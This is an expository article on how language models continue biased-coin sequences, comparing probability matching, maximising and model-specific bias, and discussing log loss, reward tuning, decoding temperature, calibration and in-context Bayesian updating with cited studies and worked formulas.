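# How language models continue sequences with statistical patterns: frequency matching, maximising and model-specific bias

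## Matching, maximising and bias: the three possible answers

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, and a further step uses those probabilities to produce the output. The text can be a sequence with a statistical pattern, such as the results of repeated coin flips. Researchers use such sequences to study what a model picks up from the data in its input, because they know the correct statistics and the answer is a single word.

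Suppose a user tells a model that a coin came up heads 70 times and tails 30 times in 100 flips, and asks what comes next. If the model does probability matching, it gives each outcome about as often as it has occurred, so about 70% of its answers are heads. If it maximises, it answers heads every time. Its answers can also reflect model-specific bias, a preference for certain outputs that comes from one model's weights (the numbers set in training) rather than from the frequencies it was given. Zaroukian, in *Exploring Cognitive Biases in LLM Predictions*, considered all three as explanations for the answers of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Results often fall between matching and maximising, with the model giving the more common outcome more often than it occurred but not every time. This is called boosting.

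Bias can produce any percentage, which makes it hard to spot in a single result. Swapping the labels helps. When the prompt reports 70 tails and 30 heads instead of the reverse, a matcher's share of heads falls from 70% to 30% and a maximiser's from 100% to 0%, while a model biased only towards the word "heads" keeps producing it at the same rate. Mixtures of these behaviours are harder to identify. Suppose a model answers heads 90% of the time when heads is more common and 50% of the time when tails is more common. Averaged over the two prompts, it names the more common outcome 70% of the time, as a matcher would, but it doesn't match the frequencies in either prompt.

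Preferences of this kind are easy to find in current models. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) used a two-player guessing game in which models named one of two letters. When they answered immediately, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B picked K over Q in 64.7% of replies and Google's Gemma 4 31B did so in 38.4%. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning was closer to even on that pair but picked W over Z 25.9% of the time. These letter preferences largely disappeared when the models reasoned in writing first, with all three coming within three percentage points of an even split on every pair. However, they still favoured whichever letter the prompt listed first, Nemotron in 81.9% of replies.

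### What matching costs

The two strategies differ in how often they are right, provided that the outcomes are independent, meaning that no flip affects another. Let p be the probability of the commoner outcome and q the share of guesses that name it. A guess is correct when guess and outcome are both the commoner one or both the rarer one:

accuracy = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

A matcher sets q = p, so its expected accuracy is p² + (1 − p)². With p = 0.7, this is 0.49 + 0.09, or 58%. A maximiser sets q = 1 and is right 70% of the time. Boosting q to 0.85 gives 64%. The formula for expected accuracy rearranges to (1 − p) + q(2p − 1), a straight line in q, so whenever p is above one half, accuracy rises with q and is highest at q = 1.

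Matching is less accurate than maximising by (2p − 1)(1 − p), which is 12 percentage points here. The gap peaks at 12.5 points when p is 0.75 and falls to zero as p approaches one half or one. These figures assume that the trials are independent. If a hidden rule generated the sequence, someone who knew the rule would guess heads on 70% of trials and be right on every trial.

### How people handle the same task

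Psychologists ran this experiment on people in the 1950s. Participants watched one of two lights come on and guessed which would be next, and they tended to guess each light about as often as it lit, a pattern called probability matching. Koehler and James (2014), in *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow*, review the later research and note why this puzzled theorists: guessing the rarer light gives a lower chance of the same payment. Vulkan (2000), in *An Economist’s Perspective on Probability Matching*, found conflicting views on what the term covers and on whether the data are valid. One problem is that a group's average can match the frequencies when no individual does. If one light comes on 70% of the time, and 40% of a group maximise by always guessing it while the other 60% guess each light equally often, the group's average is also 70%.

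Scoring each person separately avoids that problem. Koehler and James (2009), in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, told or showed students that 40 draws from a bag had produced 30 marbles of one colour and 10 of another. The students then guessed the colours of 20 more draws, earning 50 cents for each correct guess. Each student's score was (C − E)/(1 − E), where C is the share of guesses that named the more common colour and E is the student's own estimate of how common it was. Exact matching scores 0 and exact maximising scores 1. Of the 102 students in the analysis, 46 scored 0 and 14 scored 1. Using the student's estimate instead of the true share makes sense because a student who believes the share is 65% and guesses that colour 65% of the time is matching, even if the estimate is wrong. The same difficulty arises when a language model miscounts its prompt.

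After the game, the students ranked several strategies by expected earnings, and 18 of the 46 strict matchers ranked maximising above the strategy they had just used. Koehler and James take this as a sign that matching comes to mind unaided, while maximising mostly does not. A second study, with hypothetical payments, found nearly the same. There were 46 strict matchers and 11 strict maximisers, and 15 of the matchers ranked maximising above matching on the questionnaire.

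Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy, in *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice*, found that large payments, regular feedback and extensive training each contributed to maximising. They counted a participant as a maximiser after 50 consecutive guesses of the more common outcome. Six of 16 people did so in an experiment of 300 trials, and 8 of 12 did in one of 1,800. One can read these figures as evidence for or against human rationality, because many participants eventually maximised but took hundreds of trials to do so, even though they learned after every 50 trials how well an optimal strategy would have scored.

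Feedback moves people towards maximising even when it gives them no new information. In an experiment that Koehler and James describe in their review, participants knew the probabilities from the start, yet those who saw the outcomes of their guesses shifted further towards maximising than those who did not. Encouraging people to deliberate also increases maximising. In a card-guessing task from the same review, 15% of people maximised when the experimenters likened the task to a lottery, compared with 43% when they presented it as a test of statistical competence and asked people to reconsider their first answers.

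The evidence on summaries is mixed. People in a simulated medical-diagnosis task chose much less erratically when they could look at summaries of earlier cases. In the marble experiment, however, half the students saw only the totals and half saw the marbles one by one, and Koehler and James found no difference in how much the two groups matched. These human results are not a sound basis for predicting that a language model will maximise more when its prompt gives "70 heads, 30 tails" instead of listing the flips.

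Whether people think about one outcome or a whole series makes a large difference. Koehler and James had some participants bet on ten different games of chance, each with a 70% favourite, and others bet ten times on a single game with the same odds. In the varied games, 70% of people maximised strictly and 3% matched strictly, compared with 44% and 38% in the repeated game. They attribute this to the expectation that a repeated game creates about the series (seven of one outcome, three of the other), which people then copy into their guesses.

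Some rival explanations of matching don't require any grasp of frequencies. One is win-stay, lose-shift, in which a person repeats a guess after a success and changes it after a failure. With two outcomes, this means always guessing the last outcome. If green comes up on 70% of trials, a person following the rule also guesses green on 70% of trials in the long run and scores 58%, without counting anything. *The smart potential behind probability matching* (Gaissmaier and Schooler, 2008) found that some matchers follow this shortcut, and in one of the paper's two experiments these were people with low working-memory capacity.

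Other matchers in that study were searching for a pattern. They do worse when the sequence is random, but Gaissmaier and Schooler found them more likely to discover a pattern when there was one. The marble experiment counts against pattern search as a complete explanation, since people matched just as much when they had seen only totals and could not have used a pattern, but it does not rule out that some people search. Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021), in *To maximize or randomize?*, found more randomising among people who reported seeing a pattern in a financial game, and also among those who had taken classes in probability and statistics. This last result is hard to reconcile with the studies Koehler and James reviewed, where maximisers tended to score higher on tests of cognitive ability and reflection.

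The percentage of heads in a model's output does not identify the process that produced it. A model could output 70% heads by tallying the earlier flips, copying the latest one, trying to fill a quota, or searching for a rule and failing to find one.

### What a language model puts out

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, given all the text so far. This is the token probability, and it exists before any token appears in the output. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

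P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

A model assigns probabilities across its whole vocabulary, so those of the two outcomes rarely sum to 1. After a list of coin flips, a model might give "heads" 0.66, "tails" 0.31 and everything else 0.03. Heads then has 0.66/0.97, or 68%, of the probability given to the two valid answers. Several strings can also name the same outcome, such as "Heads" and "The coin landed on heads", so careful measurement means adding up their probabilities.

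A separate rule, called decoding, turns the probabilities into text. The program may draw each token at random in proportion to its probability, or always take the most probable one. A setting called temperature adjusts the random draw. Values below 1 sharpen the probabilities, which brings the draw closer to always taking the most probable token, and values above 1 flatten them.

The model computes each prediction from all the preceding text, so the flips in the prompt change its predictions without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning, and in the 70/30 task the model has to learn from the flips in the prompt. Before the prompt contains any flips, the model's predictions come from its training, which usually has more than one stage. A base model has only been trained to predict text. A tuned model has been trained further to follow instructions or to produce responses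 that earn a high reward, often a score that reflects human preferences.

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, argue that these stages suit different tasks, and that researchers often confuse them. Their example is a biased coin. If the text continues a faithful record of flips, the ideal model should give heads its true probability, because that is how often heads comes next in such a record. If the text asks someone who has not seen the flip to predict it, the model should answer heads with probability 1. Even if the coin lands heads only 70% of the time, splitting the probability 70/30 would make the prediction worse. The same holds for ordinary language. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", the probability of "are" should reflect how often writers continue that way. If a model is asked which word is most likely to come next, it should answer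 "are" every time, provided that is the most common continuation.

On this view, matching and maximising can both be correct, and the wording of a prompt may decide between them. "Heads, tails, heads, heads," is a sequence to continue, while "Predict the next flip" is a request for a best guess. This argument concerns an ideal model, but real training text contains not only faithful records and guesses but also many invented flips that land on heads because writers prefer heads. Wagner and Abend cite evidence that models generally favour heads even when the prompt specifies a fair coin. A preference that many models share is a bias but not a model-specific one, and only comparing models can distinguish the two.

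### Three levels of measurement

"How often does the model answer heads?" can refer to three different quantities.

| What the researcher records | Matching at 70/30 | Maximising |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the next token | 0.7 on the commoner outcome | Close to 1 on the commoner outcome |
| One answer to each of 100 fresh prompts | About 70 name the commoner outcome | All 100 name it |
| Ten answers in one reply | About 7 name the commoner outcome | All 10 name it |

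The decoding rule alone can determine whether a model's answers match or maximise. If a model assigns heads a probability of 0.7 and the program draws at random, about 70 of 100 fresh prompts produce heads, so the answers match. If the program instead takes the most probable token, all 100 produce heads and the answers maximise, even though the model and its probabilities are the same. Identical answers are therefore weak evidence about what the model learned from the prompt unless the decoding rule is known. Answers are also harder to interpret when the model writes out its reasoning first, because the final answer then depends on that reasoning.

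Several answers in one reply are a different case again, because each answer becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next. After writing "heads, heads, heads", the model may raise the probability of tails to restore the balance or lower it to extend the streak. Ten independent draws with a 0.7 probability of heads would give exactly seven heads only about 27% of the time, and all heads about 3% of the time. If nearly every reply has exactly seven heads, the model is composing a series to match the 70% proportion rather than drawing at random, much as people seem to do when they bet on a repeated game.

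The same model and data can therefore lead to opposite conclusions at different levels. Zaroukian, for example, found that GPT-4o mini named the more common outcome almost every time in single answers but not in runs of ten. Asking a model to write down the probability of heads does not resolve this either, because the reply "70%" is itself a string of generated tokens and may not match the probability the model gives to "heads" when the next token is the result of the flip.

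## What next-token training and decoding favour

In pretraining, developers run a model over a large body of text and score the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The score is the log loss, the negative logarithm of that probability. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.7 gives a loss of about 0.36, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats this many times.

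### Why prediction training favours matching

Suppose that in the training text, heads follows a certain context in a share p of cases and tails follows in the rest. If the model gives heads a probability of q, its expected loss is

L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The derivative of the loss with respect to q simplifies to (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). It is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the loss is lowest when q matches p.

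With p = 0.7, the expected loss is 0.611 at q = 0.7, compared with 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 0.765 at q = 0.9. At q = 0.99 it is 1.389, and it grows without limit as q approaches 1, because raising q further barely reduces the loss on heads while the loss on tails keeps increasing. The minimum loss of 0.611 comes from the randomness of the coin, which no model can remove.

Statisticians call a score strictly proper if only the true probabilities give the best expected result. Aboulalaâ (2026) notes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that minimising log loss is the same as maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the training text most probable. The loss for a whole text is the sum of the losses at each position, so the same argument applies to every context, weighted by how often it occurs.

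A real model rarely sees the same long context twice, so it cannot just copy observed frequencies and has to generalise from similar contexts. It is not obvious that training would then get the probabilities right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation based on calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives 70% confidence are correct. If only 60% were correct, lowering the confidence in all such cases would reduce the loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce the loss. They assume, with only partial proof, that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy for a model to learn.

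Their experiments support this. They ran over 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics questions, drew 50 responses to each question at temperature 1, and grouped responses with the same meaning. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, including those with fewer than a billion weights.

But calibration is a weaker property than matching. Suppose half the coins in a dataset land heads 70% of the time and the other half 30%. A model that always gives heads a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated over the whole dataset, but it doesn't match any of the coins. Log loss does favour telling the coins apart, because doing so lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.611.

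### What a reward for correct answers favours

Now suppose a model receives a reward of 1 for each correct guess and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is its accuracy, which is highest at q = 1, as the previous section showed. Wagner and Abend make the same point about tuning on human preferences. In the simplest form of this tuning, a model gets the most reward by putting all its probability on the response with the highest reward.

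Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the best solution under this penalty:

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(V(a)/τ) / Z

Here π₀(a) is the original probability of answer a, V(a) is its expected reward, τ is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. For a model that starts at 70/30, heads has an expected reward of 0.7 and tails 0.3, so the odds of heads to tails become (0.7/0.3) × exp(0.4/τ). The probability of heads is then about 78% at τ = 1, 84% at τ = 0.5 and 99% at τ = 0.1. It never reaches 100%, because any answer that starts with some probability keeps some. A penalised reward therefore favours boosting, which becomes near-maximising as the penalty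 weakens. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) similarly describes the process as moving probability around within the pretrained distribution.

How much the penalty helps is disputed. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the reward objective itself pushes the model towards a single outcome, and that the penalty only opposes this push and needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, which leads to choices in proportion to reward. In the coin game, with expected rewards of 0.7 and 0.3, that would produce matching. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) partly blames the direction of the KL divergence. Pretraining heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to something that occurs. The standard reward objective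 uses the divergence in the opposite direction, which penalises a model only lightly for dropping some good answers when it cannot represent all of them.

### How decoding changes the answer

Even if the token probabilities match, the output may not. With two outcomes, sampling at temperature T changes a probability of p to

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

Sampling at temperature T raises the odds to the power 1/T. At T = 0.5, odds of 7 to 3 for heads become 49 to 9, so heads comes up 84.5% of the time.

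| Token probability of heads | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.6 | T = 0.5 | T near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 52.5% | 55% | 58.3% | 59.9% | 100% |
| 0.70 | 60.4% | 70% | 80.4% | 84.5% | 100% |
| 0.90 | 75% | 90% | 97.5% | 98.8% | 100% |

At a temperature near zero, a model that gives heads a probability of 0.55 produces the same output as one that gives it 0.90. A small bias can also reverse the result, since a model that gives heads 0.49 would always answer tails.

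Many systems also remove unlikely tokens before drawing. In top-p sampling, the program keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold. Aboulalaâ reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, documents a temperature of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.95 for its model. If the program applies temperature first, as is conventional, a 70/30 coin becomes 80/20, which boosts heads but leaves tails possible. With the same settings, a 90/10 coin becomes 97.5/2.5, and heads alone passes the threshold, so the output is always heads, which is maximising.

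Temperature also acts on tokens rather than outcomes. Suppose a model splits a 70% probability of heads across three spellings, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, and gives the single token "tails" 0.30. At T = 1, the output is heads 70% of the time. At T = 0.5, this falls to about 65%, and near zero the program always picks "tails", the less likely outcome. Prompts that fix the exact form of the answer reduce this problem.

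Boosted output is therefore hard to interpret. If a model answers heads 84.5% of the time, its token probability may be 0.70, matching the frequency in the prompt, with a temperature of 0.5, or it may be 0.845 with a temperature of 1. Training on a reward with a penalty of about τ = 0.47 would also take a model from 70% to 84.5%. Where the developer makes token probabilities available, reading them separates the effect of decoding from the other causes. A prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails also helps, because changing the temperature leaves a 50/50 probability unchanged, while a bias towards the word "heads" would still show.

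Researchers cannot always control these settings. Aboulalaâ reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set the default temperature to 1.0 for developers but do not disclose the settings in their chat products, and that several frontier models now reject any temperature other than the default.

### Three correct probabilities for one coin

Matching the training text is the right target for log loss, but it may not be what a user wants. Wagner and Abend distinguish three aims. The two described earlier are estimating the distribution of text (how writers would continue) and giving the best response. The third is estimating the distribution of events (how often each outcome happens in the world). The distributions of text and events differ if, for example, a coin lands heads 70% of the time but writers who mention such coins say heads 80% of the time.

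| Aim | Correct probability of heads |
|---|---|
| Estimate the distribution of text | 0.8 |
| Estimate the distribution of events | 0.7 |
| Give the best response | 1 |

A model can reproduce the probabilities in its training text perfectly and still be wrong about the world, because text and event probabilities agree only if the text consists of faithful reports. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

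Whether a model trained only on text would give the best response depends on who seems to be answering. In Wagner and Abend's formal account, the probability of an answer is a sum over the ways the speaker might choose, each weighted by how likely it is given the prompt. If the prompt implies a rational guesser who knows the odds, heads gets all the probability. But they acknowledge that real people add randomness to their guesses. Suppose 60% of the guessers in the training text say heads 70% of the time, matching the coin, and the other 40% always say heads. The probability of heads that minimises log loss is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 1, or 0.82. The model would be matching the guessers, but a researcher who compared it with the coin's 0.7 would call the result boosting.

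On this account, developers can change the answer by tuning a model to behave like a particular kind of speaker, and users can change it by putting examples of that speaker's answers in the prompt. Wagner and Abend think that, of the common ways to use a model, only explicitly asking for the probability targets the distribution of events. This works only if the model can infer that distribution, which its training text may not report faithfully.

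### What tuning does to calibration and variety

A model that gives the best response puts more probability on its answer than the answer's chance of being right. Wagner and Abend therefore find it unsurprising that studies report worse calibration after tuning, and they object to treating this as a failure. Their objection is fair for a system that only has to answer questions, but the worse calibration can be a large problem for a user who wants to read the token probabilities as estimates of frequency.

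In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) compared base and tuned versions of three small models on three multiple-choice tests. They measured calibration error, the average gap between the probability a model gave its chosen answer and how often it was right. On MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B's error rose from 4.4 to 21.3 percentage points after tuning, while its accuracy barely changed (71.8% to 71.7%). The error rose in all nine comparisons, though only from 8.0 to 8.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school science.

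When the models were also asked to state their confidence as a number, the tuned models gave higher figures in all nine comparisons, but the error of those figures fell in six. Tuning can therefore make a model's stated confidence more accurate while making its token probabilities less accurate.

Tuning a model with log loss should also preserve its calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO). Supervised fine-tuning applies log loss to example responses, while DPO trains a model to favour the better of two responses. The DPO version was badly calibrated and the other two were better, as their theory predicts.

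*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) notes that the public description of the tuned version of Mistral-7B-v0.3, a newer Mistral model, mentions supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning from human feedback. In Proskurina and colleagues' comparison, this model's error on MMLU still rose from 1.2 to 22.3 points. The two experiments used different questions and formats, so their results do not directly conflict. Log loss favours matching only the fine-tuning examples, so a model that matches confident, correct demonstrations may be overconfident on an exam.

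Written reasoning also disturbs calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models became underconfident on grade-school mathematics when they reasoned before answering. The most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but its share of the answers was much lower than its accuracy.

Tuned models also give less varied answers than base models, and raising the temperature does not fully restore the variety. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared Meta's Llama-3.1 base model with four tuned versions. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned models strongly favoured 7. The base model also chose 7 most often, but its answers were much more even, so the preference probably began in pretraining and grew with tuning. West and Potts then raised the temperature of the smaller tuned models, to as much as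 3, until their next-token probabilities were at least as spread out as the base model's. The tuned models' answers were still less even, apparently because much of the extra randomness went to tokens that were not valid answers.

This matters in games where an opponent can exploit predictable moves. West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that read their token probabilities and countered the most likely move. Random play would break even. The base model with 70 billion weights lost 15 more games per hundred than it won, and Meta's own tuned version lost 50 more than it won.

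Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that a model can lose most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on rewards. They studied Olmo 3, a family of models with public versions from each stage of tuning, and generated 16 responses to each prompt across 15 tasks. They measured variety by how much the responses differed in meaning. In the version tuned to reason, supervised fine-tuning alone removed 62% of the base model's variety, and later stages changed little. Six models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their variety on average.

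This result makes sense given the fine-tuning data. Two other models had written the roughly 2.3 million reasoning examples, so log loss favoured matching two narrow sources. The reward-only models may have kept their variety partly because training changed them so little. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they got 49% to 61% right on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model. Rewards did reduce variety in Olmo 3's general-purpose version, whose reinforcement learning stage used no KL penalty and removed variety equal to 37% of the base model's on the same problems.

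Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues found that when they counted only correct responses, 83% of the drop remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% on a set of programming problems. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) makes the related theoretical point that reinforcement learning can make a model's output less random by making it more accurate, without reducing the variety of its correct answers. If a coin is biased towards heads, fewer answers of "tails" would be an improvement to someone grading guesses but an error to someone who wanted a realistic series of flips.

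Further training can reverse some of the narrowing. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning 12 models to produce calibrated probabilities and testing them on 102 open-ended prompts. In 1,101 of the 1,224 model-prompt combinations, the number of tokens needed to cover 90% of the next-token probability increased. The effect on complete outputs was less consistent. Qwen and Gemma models produced a larger number of distinct answers on most prompts, while Llama models produced fewer.

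### Prompts unlike the training text

In the derivation of matching, p is the frequency with which heads follows a context in the training text. Even for an ideal model, this can differ from the frequency of heads in the prompt. Suppose half the coin records in the training text came from fair coins and half from coins that land heads 70% of the time. After 7 heads in 10 flips, there is about a 69% chance that the coin is biased, and the prediction with the lowest expected loss is 64% heads. After 70 heads in 100 flips, the same calculation gives almost exactly 70%. If the flips appeared in a statistics textbook, though, the next words might well be about whether the coin is fair.

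The argument is weaker still for prompts that are very rare in training. Nakkiran and colleagues predict calibration only for data like the training data, and they have to assume that it holds on each set of test questions, since a good average could hide errors on any one set. Training may also do little to correct errors on rare prompts. If a model gives heads a probability of 0.9 when the correct probability is 0.7, its expected loss on that token is 0.154 too high. If one context in a billion is like this, correcting the error would lower the average training loss by only roughly 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Two models could therefore predict ordinary text equally well and give very different answers to an artificial question about a coin.

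## How examples in the prompt change the predicted frequency

The coin calculation at the end of the previous section allowed for only two kinds of coin. A more general assumption is that the coin's chance of heads, θ, could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely before the first flip. Bayes' rule then weights each value of θ by how probable it makes the observed flips. After k heads in n flips, that weight is proportional to θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and averaging θ with these weights gives the probability of heads on the next flip:

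P(heads) = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability of heads on the next flip as (heads + 1) / (flips + 2). This is 0.5 before any flips, 0.667 after 7 heads in 10 flips, and 71/102, or 0.696, after 70 heads in 100. A predictor that starts with a uniform prior over the coin's bias thus comes very close to matching the observed frequency once it has seen enough flips. The formula is a useful benchmark for in-context learning because it gives the exact amount each new example should move the prediction.

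Other starting assumptions give other predictions. Statisticians often describe them with a Beta distribution, a family of priors with two parameters, α and β. The prediction becomes

P(heads) = (α + k) / (α + β + n)

The parameters act like imaginary flips counted before the real ones, with α heads and β tails. The uniform prior corresponds to one imaginary head and one imaginary tail. A prior with 7 imaginary heads and 3 imaginary tails starts at 0.7, and after 30 heads in 100 real flips it predicts 37/110, or 0.34. A prior with 70 imaginary heads and 30 imaginary tails also starts at 0.7, but the same real flips lower it only to 0.5. The prediction always lies between the prior's starting value and the observed frequency.

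### Models that start with a bias towards heads

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) compared real models with this standard in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They tested small open models from 2023 and 2024: Gemma-2-2B, Phi-2, Phi-3.5-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and OLMoE, most in both base and tuned versions. They read the token probabilities directly, so decoding did not affect the results.

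Each prompt was an unfinished sentence such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and the researchers averaged over 50 wordings. If a model's vocabulary split "tails" into two tokens, they multiplied the probabilities of the parts. They then rescaled the probabilities of heads and tails to sum to 1. To measure error they used the total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

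TVD = ½ Σ |p(outcome) − p̂(outcome)|

Here p is the correct probability and p̂ is the model's. With two outcomes, the TVD is the difference between the correct and predicted probabilities of heads, so a model that gives heads 0.6 when the correct value is 0.7 has a TVD of 0.1.

Every model favoured heads when the prompt contained no flips, though by different amounts. Gupta and colleagues then added a sentence stating the coin's bias: "When I flip coins, they land on heads X% of the time." This had little effect on the base models, which still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, whatever the value of X. The tuned models matched the stated bias somewhat better, especially when X was 0 or 100, but they still leaned towards heads.

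A test with only a 70/30 coin could have missed this, because a model that always gives heads 0.7 would appear to match.

### What examples add

Listing example flips in the prompt ("heads, then on tails, then on tails") worked much better than stating the coin's bias. The examples moved the predictions of both versions of Llama-3.1-8B towards the true bias, and as few as three made a significant difference. However, Gupta and colleagues found that a gap between the predictions and the true bias remained even after 100 examples.

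Part of the gap between a model's prediction and a coin's true bias is unavoidable, because 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time rarely contain exactly 70 heads. After those flips, an ideal predictor with a uniform prior would still be off by about 4 percentage points on average. After only three flips of a 20% coin, its predictions would average 32%, so a large error after so few flips does not show that a model updates incorrectly.

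Gupta and colleagues compared versions of Pythia, a family of base models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion weights and trained on the same data. Larger versions didn't follow a stated bias any better, and the largest was often worse than the smaller ones at using examples. In a parallel experiment with dice, examples helped both base and tuned models, but helped base models more.

### Why recent flips count for more

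The formula above gives every flip the same weight, regardless of when it occurred. Gupta and colleagues tested whether models do the same by changing the coin halfway through a sequence. The first 50 flips came from a coin with a 75% chance of heads and the next 50 from one with a 25% chance. A predictor that weights all flips equally would predict about 50% heads at the end, but the models adapted to the new coin faster than that.

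To describe this, Gupta and colleagues added a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. Before each new flip, the predictor multiplies both of its counts by γ, and then adds 1 to the count for the outcome that occurred:

α ← γα + (1 if heads, otherwise 0)

β ← γβ + (1 if tails, otherwise 0)

The prediction is still α/(α + β). With γ = 1, this is the original formula. With γ = 0.9, the latest flip has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. As the prompt gets longer, the sum of the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, approaches 1/(1 − γ), which is the predictor's effective memory. For γ = 0.9 this limit is 10, so even a very long prompt provides no more than about 10 flips' worth of evidence.

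In the changing-coin experiment, a predictor with a memory of 10 flips (γ = 0.9) would adapt much faster than one that weights all flips equally. Ten flips after the change, it would predict about 42% heads on average, compared with 66% for the equal-weight predictor. Twenty flips after the change, the figures would be 31% and 60%.

Gupta and colleagues found the value of γ that best fitted each model. The last two columns of the table follow from these values.

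| Model | Best-fitting γ | Effective memory, in flips | Share of weight on the latest flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B, base | 0.327 | 1.5 | 67% |
| Gemma-2-2B, base | 0.491 | 2.0 | 51% |
| Gemma-2-2B, tuned | 0.309 | 1.4 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.881 | 8.4 | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 0.466 | 1.9 | 53% |
| Phi-2 | 0.878 | 8.2 | 12% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.690 | 3.2 | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 0.911 | 11.2 | 9% |

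Gupta and colleagues conclude that tuned models generally discount older flips more than base models do. But the table has only three pairs of base and tuned models, and in the Mistral pair the tuned model discounts them less.

When γ is below 0.5, the latest flip outweighs all the earlier ones combined, so the most probable next outcome is always a repeat of the last one. If the program always took the most probable token, four of these eight models would copy the previous flip. On a long sequence with 70% heads, they would predict heads about 70% of the time, as would a frequency matcher or a person following win-stay, lose-shift. The average probability they assign to heads would also be close to 70%, even though individual predictions would swing sharply from one flip to the next.

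Discounting older flips makes sense if the coin might change, and nothing in a list of flips guarantees that it won't. With a constant coin, however, discounting keeps the predictions from converging. If Llama-3.1-8B's fitted value also applied to a constant 70% coin, the base model's predictions would keep varying with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for the ideal predictor after 100 flips.

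That complicates the paper's main conclusion that models broadly follow Bayesian updating and go wrong mostly because of poor priors. In the discounted formula, the prior's imaginary flips fade at the same rate as the real ones. Even with the highest fitted γ, less than a thousandth of the prior's weight would remain after 100 flips. A biased prior can therefore explain errors early in a sequence, but not the gap that remains at the end. Discounting could explain that gap, and so could a preference for the word "heads" that does not fade with evidence.

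Gupta and colleagues also checked whether attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, explained how accurately the models updated. They found almost no correlation between the total attention a model gave to a block of flips and the quality of its prediction. An attention circuit could still carry out the updating, because total attention indicates little about what information the attention passes on.

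### How much evidence a belief is worth

*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why examples worked when stating the bias did not. The study tested nine open tuned models with 8 to 397 billion weights, giving them the same information in several forms, including a list of flips, the totals and a statement of the probability. It then measured the token probability of heads as the next outcome and the model's stated estimate of how many of the next 100 tosses would be heads. An ideal predictor would always give the same proportion for both.

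In the smaller models, a list of flips in the prompt mainly changed the token probability, while a probability stated in the prompt mainly changed the estimate the model gave when asked. For Llama-3.1-8B, raising the share of heads in a list of 64 flips by 10 points raised the token probability of heads by 7.4 points. Raising the probability stated in the prompt by 10 points changed it by only 0.1 points. Gupta and colleagues measured only token probabilities, so they would have seen little effect from a stated probability even if the model could repeat it when asked. This difference was smaller in larger models. In Qwen3.8-27B, the model's estimate followed the share of heads in a list of 64 flips almost exactly.

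Li and colleagues also measured how much new evidence changes a model's prediction. With a uniform prior, one head in two flips and 20 heads in 40 both give a prediction of 0.5, but another head raises the first prediction to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51. To measure this difference, they gave each model some initial evidence, added 16 new flips, and compared how much the old and new evidence affected the answer. They then calculated how many new flips would have the same effect as the old evidence. For an ideal predictor, 64 old flips have the same effect as 64 new ones.

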